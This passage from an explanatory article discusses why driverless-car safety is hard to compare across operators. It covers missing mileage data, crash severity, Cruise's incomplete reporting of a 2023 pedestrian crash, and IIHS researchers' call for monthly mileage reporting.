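No other operator has comparable evidence. Companies must report crashes but not mileage, and IIHS says that only Waymo volunteers the number of miles its cars drive without a human driver. Teoh and colleagues looked in the records for 2021 to 2024 for crashes that people would probably have reported to the police, and found 50 involving Cruise vehicles, ten involving Zoox vehicles and ten involving other companies' vehicles. Ten crashes would be an excellent record for Zoox if its cars had driven ten million miles but a terrible one if they had driven one million, and nobody outside the company can tell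 which distance is closer to the actual figure.

Crash severity adds a little information, but not enough to rank the companies. About 35% of Cruise's reported crashes were serious enough to count, compared with 18% of Waymo's. That could mean Cruise had a higher rate of serious crashes per mile, or only that it had fewer trivial ones.

The Cruise case also shows how much measurements of reliability depend on honest reporting. In 2023, one of Cruise's cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. NHTSA later reached a consent order with the company over its failure to report the crash fully. Waymo reasonably argues that its reports are reliable because the regulator can investigate and punish omissions, but Cruise failed to report fully under the same rules.

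Teoh and colleagues warn against applying Waymo's results to other companies' cars, which may have different sensors and software and drive on different streets. The results also don't apply to driver-assistance systems in private cars that need a person ready to take over. A crash rate for such a car measures the driver and the system together. IIHS notes that supervising a system is monotonous enough to wear down a driver's attention.

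In June 2025, NHTSA raised the amount of damage that makes a crash reportable, so a company's crash count could have dropped that summer without any change in its driving. The new threshold is closer to the one for human drivers, so researchers should spend less time reading crash descriptions. To make other operators' reliability measurable, Teoh and colleagues recommend that NHTSA also require every company to report its mileage by month and location, separating driverless from supervised miles.
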